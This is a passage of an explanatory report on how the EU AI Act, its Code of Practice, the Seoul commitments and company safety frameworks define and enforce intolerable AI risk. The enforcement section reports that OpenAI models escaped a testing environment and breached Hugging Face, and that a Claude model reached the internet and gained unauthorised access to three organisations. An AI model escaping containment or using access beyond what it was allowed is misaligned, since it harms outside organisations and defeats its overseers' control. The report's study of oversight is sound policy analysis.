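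Article 55 imposes four duties on providers. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk before releasing a model.

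### What the Code of Practice adds

The most detailed treatment of these risks is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable". The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Providers can choose whether to sign the Code.

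A signatory first writes a safety framework describing its tests, criteria and safeguards, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then lists the systemic risks of each model. It has some discretion over which risks to include, but it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these as the risks providers must manage by default. Of the four, only manipulation also appears in Article 5.

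Next, the signatory analyses each risk by testing the model, working through scenarios and estimating the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate as a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

The signatory then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards. The Code does not specify an acceptable number of deaths or probability of disaster.

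A provider might set two risk tiers for biological weapons. A model would reach the lower tier if it noticeably sped up a trained biologist's work on a dangerous pathogen, and the upper tier if it helped a novice succeed where they would otherwise fail. The provider's framework would require filters on dangerous questions at the lower tier. At the upper tier, it would also require strong protection against theft of the model and limit some biological work to vetted users.

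A new model's test scores put it just below the upper tier. The testers suspect they missed some of its capabilities, so the provider applies its safety margin and treats the model as upper-tier. Outsiders then bypass the filters in an afternoon, and the provider concludes that the risk is not acceptable.

The Code's firmest rule is that signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. They must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. These duties also apply if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

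In the example, the provider spends six weeks improving its filters and security. The next group of attackers fails, and the provider decides the risk is now acceptable and releases the model. The model still contains the same information about pathogens. "Not acceptable" under the Code therefore describes the residual risk at a given moment, and the usual response is to try again with better safeguards.

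Before release, the signatory must give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for releasing the model, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of who influenced the decision. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check how the provider interpreted its results. The Code doesn't require the Office's approval for release. After release, the signatory must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that providers have already assessed.

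### The ground for calling a risk unacceptable

Unlike most of Article 5, the Code mainly asks whether probability and severity together are too high, which is HSE's question without HSE's numbers.

The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. It applies the principle mainly to identifying risks, where signatories should consider current trends in adoption and research. It does not require them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as Gardiner's principle would when its conditions hold. The safety margin is a stronger constraint because it can stop a release when the evidence is uncertain, but the provider decides how large a margin is "appropriate".

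Providers' criteria may also depend on a model's benefits, since Samwald and colleagues' rules on acceptance neither require nor forbid weighing them. One company could therefore reject a given chance of disaster while another accepts it because its model might cure diseases, provided each could justify its criterion to the AI Office.

### Who signed

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

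A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the duties in *Article 55*. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard, the article requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". For providers that do sign, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the Act.

When they wrote the chapter, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since by some estimates hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or let providers contest the presumption quickly.

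### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the AI Office. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement, lists them by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
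| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| 101 | Impose fines |

These powers mean that the Office does not have to accept a company's tiers if it thinks they are too lenient, even if the company followed its own framework. The Scientific Panel can issue an alert by a simple majority of its members, and this can prompt an evaluation or a request for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Detailed rules on access to models, outside experts and fining proceedings came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

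The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with €700 million for a prohibited practice. The EU can therefore fine a company more for using AI to infer its workers' emotions than for failing to assess whether its model could help cause a pandemic. The EU can also take a model off its market, though, which may matter more to the provider than either fine.

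That power has limits. If a provider has published a model's weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A model withdrawn from Europe may also remain on sale elsewhere, so withdrawal would protect Europeans from few of the dangers on the Code's list. For example, a pathogen made with the model's help in another country could still reach them.

### The first four months of enforcement

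The Office had an early reason to use its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

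On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, did not think they were simple.

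The Commission's public language then became sharper. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should "get their house in order" and that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to the German report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Scientific Panel that the first requests to leading providers had asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring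 and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes the Commission's official position that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

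The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told journalists that the Act therefore did not apply. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

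If the lawyers are right, the gap is serious, because a model that escapes from a laboratory can do damage before its developer has sold anything. A rule tied to the market makes sense for a toy or a job-screening tool, which can't hurt the public until someone supplies it. The Code's signatories have accepted that risk management covers development before release, but the AI Office may be unable to enforce that commitment if the Act does not cover that stage.

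### Who should write the criterion

EU legislators decided which rights violations were unacceptable in most cases and banned them, but they largely left providers to decide what catastrophic risk is unacceptable, subject to review by the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must decide in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable.

There are good reasons to let providers set their own risk tiers. Nobody knows exactly how to measure how much a model would help a terrorist, and a test that challenges one generation of models may be trivial for the next. When legislators did choose a number, the compute threshold, the Code's drafters were warning about it before the Commission could enforce the duties it triggers. Providers also know their models best. They can revise their tiers in weeks, and they must reassess their frameworks at least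 once a year after release. A fixed ban on models with dangerous biological knowledge might also exclude models that safeguards could make safe.

But the provider has a great deal to gain from calling a risk acceptable, and the Code also lets it raise its own limit. It has to keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why each version changed, but a company about to reach its limit can still argue that new evidence justifies a higher one. Setting the criterion in advance therefore constrains the provider less than it seems to, unless the AI Office is prepared to reject the change.

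The AI Office needs to be able to tell when a provider's claims are wrong. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about compute and test results. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

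Orwat and colleagues objected, in discussing the high-risk tier, that the law leaves value judgments to companies. More staff would not resolve that objection. Uncertain science is a reason to let developers design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what chance of a pandemic the public should bear, because they have no special knowledge of that question.

British employers assess the risks in their own workplaces, and often know far more about them than the inspector does, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published the level at which a risk to a worker becomes unacceptable. The EU could likewise leave testing to providers and set a public limit on the risk itself. But a limit on the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would depend on estimates that nobody can yet check well, because there is no record of such events.

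## The intolerable-risk thresholds companies promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily promised to say how much catastrophic risk is too much. This was 14 months before the EU published its Code of Practice. Nine of the companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The governments at the summit issued a separate statement.

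### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments concern "severe risks" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They contain no list of severe risks, so each company chooses which ones to cover. In the text that the UK government announced jointly with South Korea, each company undertakes to:

1. set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations
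2. assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is to doing so
3. explain which mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds
4. develop or deploy a model further only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below the thresholds
5. in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all, if no mitigations can keep the risk below them

Because of the words "unless adequately mitigated", these promises limit the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, not the model's capabilities. The company itself judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

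Outsiders have a limited role. Companies should set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they don't need those actors' consent. The thresholds should align with international agreements that the home governments have joined. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company that consulted none of them could keep this promise by saying so.

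The commitments also let companies change their approach because of "the evolving state of the science", as long as they tell the public and give their reasons. This is sensible in a field where tests soon go out of date, but it makes it hard to say when a company that rewrites its thresholds has broken its commitment.

There was already some reason for doubt in 2024. At the Bletchley summit six months earlier, four major developers had agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access for pre-release testing by late April.

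### Who published a framework

The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies that had published one. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were NVIDIA and Magic, a developer of coding models.

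Six original signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must give the AI Office a framework even if it has not published one.

A published framework may also lack the thresholds the companies promised. METR found that only eight of the 16 companies had frameworks with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Cohere's framework mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR did not count it as having capability thresholds or conditions for halting a model.

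All 16 original signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop a model at all. A year and a half later, METR found that nine of their frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, but only six set conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Five frameworks compared

The table below compares the frameworks of five leading American developers. The Anthropic row is based on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The other rows describe the versions METR compared in December 2025. Companies revise these documents often.

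| Company | Dangers covered | Most serious threshold | What it triggers | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | Stronger security, monitoring and testing, and reports that outsiders review | Development and release, but only in certain competitive situations |
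| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "Critical": a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm | A halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Development and release |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | "Critical capability level": without mitigations, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Safeguards and an internal review of the case that the model is safe | Development and release |
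| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | "Critical": the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A halt | Development and release |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Failure on set tests of dangerous answers and dishonesty | No release until the model passes | Release |

"Misaligned" AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Only Google DeepMind's list includes manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always consider.

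Meta's top threshold is the closest of the five to the Seoul wording, because a model reaches it only if mitigation fails. When a model does reach it, Meta pauses development and checks whether any other barrier would keep the scenario from leading to a catastrophe. For example, a small group might be able to make a pathogen with the model's help but have no means of spreading it. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, which may then fall into a lower tier. If it finds none, development stays paused until it has adequate mitigations. The extra step could correct a false alarm, but it also lets a company change its threshold just after a model has crossed it.

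Google DeepMind's conditions are looser. The company may treat the protection of a model's weights as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used this test, they could all pass with equally weak protection. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

xAI's tests measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. Its framework sets numerical limits, for instance on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The limits apply to release, and METR found no conditions in the framework for halting development.

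Insiders make the decision at each company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, including on "accepting any residual risks".

### Two thresholds for the same danger

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold for models that help people without much expertise to make known biological or chemical weapons.

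| | OpenAI ("High") | Anthropic ("non-novel" weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| How much help | "Meaningful" assistance, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to help them "significantly" |
| What they can do with it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
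| What the company then does | Adds safeguards before release and security controls during development | Keeps up filters, access controls and constant attempts to break them |

The two thresholds look almost the same, but a model that helped a graduate make a small amount of a known toxin, with no way of spreading it, would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Magic set its threshold higher than either, at a model that lets a non-expert make "a viable pandemic agent".

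Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the baseline for measuring uplift. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone, compared with what they could do without it. If a company always compared its new models with the latest alternatives, each one might add too little uplift to cross the threshold, even as the total help available to a would-be poisoner kept growing. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the comparison at the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but for novel ones it measures uplift against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

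OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons trigger different responses. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, but neither step requires it to halt development.

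Anthropic has also changed what counts as crossing this threshold. In February 2026, a model crossed it if it could significantly help teams, such as moderately resourced groups with expert support, make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May. By July, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts who are the main barrier to making such weapons, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world, but the weapons' effects only had to be comparable to those of COVID-19. The new version requires less damage but a more specific ability, so it is hard to tell from the wording whether Anthropic has become stricter.

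### Safeguards, not refusals

Under the Seoul commitments, a company has to keep risk below its thresholds. But most of the thresholds companies then published are levels of capability, which mitigations do not lower. Companies therefore expect their models to cross these thresholds, and promise to add safeguards when they do. The thresholds work like a building rule that requires sprinklers in any building over 20 metres tall but doesn't limit how tall a building can be.

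Amazon's framework is typical. When a model crosses a "critical capability threshold", Amazon applies safeguards, and it withholds the model only if tests show that they don't adequately reduce the risk. Companies already release some models this way. Anthropic, for example, sells models with the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it plans for models that can significantly help people who have basic training.

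Capability thresholds are practical because testers can measure what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. It is much harder to estimate the chance that someone will get past the model's safeguards and kill people. Early measurement also gives the company time to prepare those safeguards, so a threshold that triggers this preparation is useful even if it doesn't prohibit anything.

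A company decides whether to refuse a risk by judging what remains of it after mitigation. The standard for that judgement is usually just a general phrase. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind wants it at "an acceptable level", and Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". These phrases serve the same purpose as "adequately" in the Seoul commitments, and the companies have not made them much more precise.

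Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes judgements of this kind. For example, it argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. These ratings make clear that the argument relies mainly on the misalignment being absent. But two readers could agree with every claim and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is intolerable.

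### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was one of the clearest attempts to do what the companies promised in Seoul. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's public commitment from September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

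Under the later version, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible too, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable as the original until its security was good enough.

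Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that arrangement on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to make its models safe while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

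Anthropic still promises to delay its "highly capable" models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. These are roughly models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
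| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which several companies are at about the same level and one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The same could be true if a competitor keeps its safety work secret, because Anthropic would then lack strong evidence that all its competitors are careful.

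In April, the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). It always had that freedom, and the addition doesn't oblige it to do anything.

### Whether the change broke a promise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also reports a more practical worry that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else has much reason to.

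Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control. That promise has no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic can cite the Seoul commitments' clause on change, and it published the new policy and its reasons, as the clause requires. But the clause allows for "the evolving state of the science", and Anthropic gave up the pause mainly because of competition.

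Anthropic's argument for the change resembles the objection to Gardiner's principle, which is that halting work on a technology may hand it to someone more reckless. The argument is serious because, if a rival would build the same model a month later with worse safeguards, a pause might achieve little and Anthropic might lose its influence over how the technology develops.

Every company can point to careless competitors as a reason not to stop. The signatories made their promises together in Seoul, which should have reduced the fear of being the only one to stop. But if each will stop only when all the others are careful, one careless company releases them all from their promises. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an attempt to solve this. It might work among a few companies that can inspect each other's safety measures, but it is unlikely to work among developers in several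 countries that keep most of their safety work private.

Under its new policy, Anthropic also judges risk differently. Every three to six months, it publishes a report explaining, among other things, whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), by contrast, has a band of risks that it refuses whatever the benefits, and an employer cannot defend a dangerous machine by showing that other factories have one too. Anthropic's own promises no longer include such a band, though its advice to the industry still includes something like it.

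Anthropic has added some procedures in exchange. If the comparison with other companies is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic. If a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, outside reviewers must publish an assessment.

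Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and grades itself on them. The goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by January 2027. Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal in October with an automated system. This work is useful, and announcing a deadline may well make a company more likely to do it. But a deadline for better tests doesn't commit the company to any particular response if the tests go badly.

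California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so the promises in it are no longer purely voluntary. But each company still writes its own thresholds. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If lawmakers keep modelling laws on company practice, Anthropic's retreat could influence future laws as well as its own conduct.

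Anthropic remains a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice after the February change, so in Europe it must still determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it proceeds. It is not yet clear whether the AI Office would accept a criterion that takes competitors' risks into account.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The new policy faced a test within nine months. Its most serious threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

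Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would produce that increase in one year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

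*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

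Anthropic can now treat its threshold as met based on what it expects from future models, so it can act before a dangerous model exists. In this respect, the wording is stricter than in February, when the threshold depended on what a model could already do. It is also harder for outsiders to check. The Seoul commitments say that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but Anthropic alone has most of the evidence about what it expects from its next models. In February, before the rewrite, the company admitted that ruling out an earlier research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

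Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, it plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour, systematically test how its models behave, and produce risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends that the industry go further, with developers able to argue strongly that well-resourced attackers could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that even the company's own chief executive could not misuse it that way. Anthropic does not promise to wait until it can make that argument, unless its competitors' situation triggers one of its conditional promises.

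The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It would have required Anthropic to hold back its more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. Abandoning the policy has therefore already changed Anthropic's obligations, though not necessarily its behavior.

### Models that companies held back

Companies sometimes hold models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

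This shows that OpenAI will withhold a planned release over safety, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's published thresholds would stop a release. The framework that METR compared has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for misalignment. Unless OpenAI had added one by September, it withheld the model under a standard it could have changed without changing any threshold. The decision also concerned a release, whereas the Seoul promise covers development too.

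Anthropic's delay went further. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Other reports, including Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), describe a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can still use the model internally, including for AI research.

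The delay was more than some observers expected. A month earlier, after reading the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not otherwise slow down on its own. Judging by the company's published promises, its policy did not require the delay. The delay is an example of the freedom to pause that Anthropic had spelled out in April.

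In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He believes that companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is a kind of red line, but it depends on a belief that no published test could refute. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

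Amodei proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law that bound every company would remove much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to bind itself. In the meantime, a pause may be less damaging than the February policy assumed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay. But that is a short delay, and investors might react differently to a pause with no end date, which is what the companies promised in Seoul if they could not bring a risk under control.

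## Putting numbers on intolerable risk

Companies promised in Seoul to stop if they could not keep a risk tolerable, but most of their thresholds are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a science graduate make a known toxin. The companies rarely state how many deaths, at what probability, would be too many. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

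The risk from a model can change even if its capabilities stay the same. For example, if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the risk rises when chemical suppliers stop checking their customers.

Other industries routinely set risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed AI companies in 2024, they found no clear limits of this sort.

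### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is tolerable. The developer then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's capabilities to actual harm, and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer estimates that ten people a year would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help, and that each has a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. If the model then increased an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which is exactly the limit. The developer therefore sets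 its capability threshold at an uplift of 0.1 percentage points. The threshold could be ten times as high if the safeguards were ten times as good, but it would have to be a tenth as high if there were a hundred attackers instead of ten.

Without a calculation like this, a company may set a threshold just because a capability could cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly reasoned this way, and pointed out that doing so can make thresholds too strict when something else would prevent the harm. It can also lead a company to guard heavily against one danger and lightly against another that is just as serious.

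A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to measure a risk first and then decide that it is acceptable. But it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, the developer could release a model that gives twice the uplift just by lowering its guess from ten attackers to five.

Koessler and colleagues therefore think that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax according to its risk estimates if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability is very beneficial.

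### What a risk threshold has to specify

A numerical risk limit means little unless it specifies which harms it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same as the old limits added up. A limit on each AI model has a similar problem, because the total risk grows with the number of models. If ten models each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they add about 1 in 1,000 a year.

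Like a measurement of uplift, the limit needs a baseline. Terrorists and hackers were a danger before chatbots existed, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds to these dangers. But they warn that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's current policy is open to this objection.

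Then someone has to choose the level of acceptable risk. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and the levels vary enormously. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

The shipping industry has tried to set its risk limit by weighing risks against benefits. Its regulators used aviation, which has a good safety record, to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it risks, and they measured benefit by company revenue. This method would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect much of the value of advances such as basic scientific discoveries.

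### The figures in Californian and New York law

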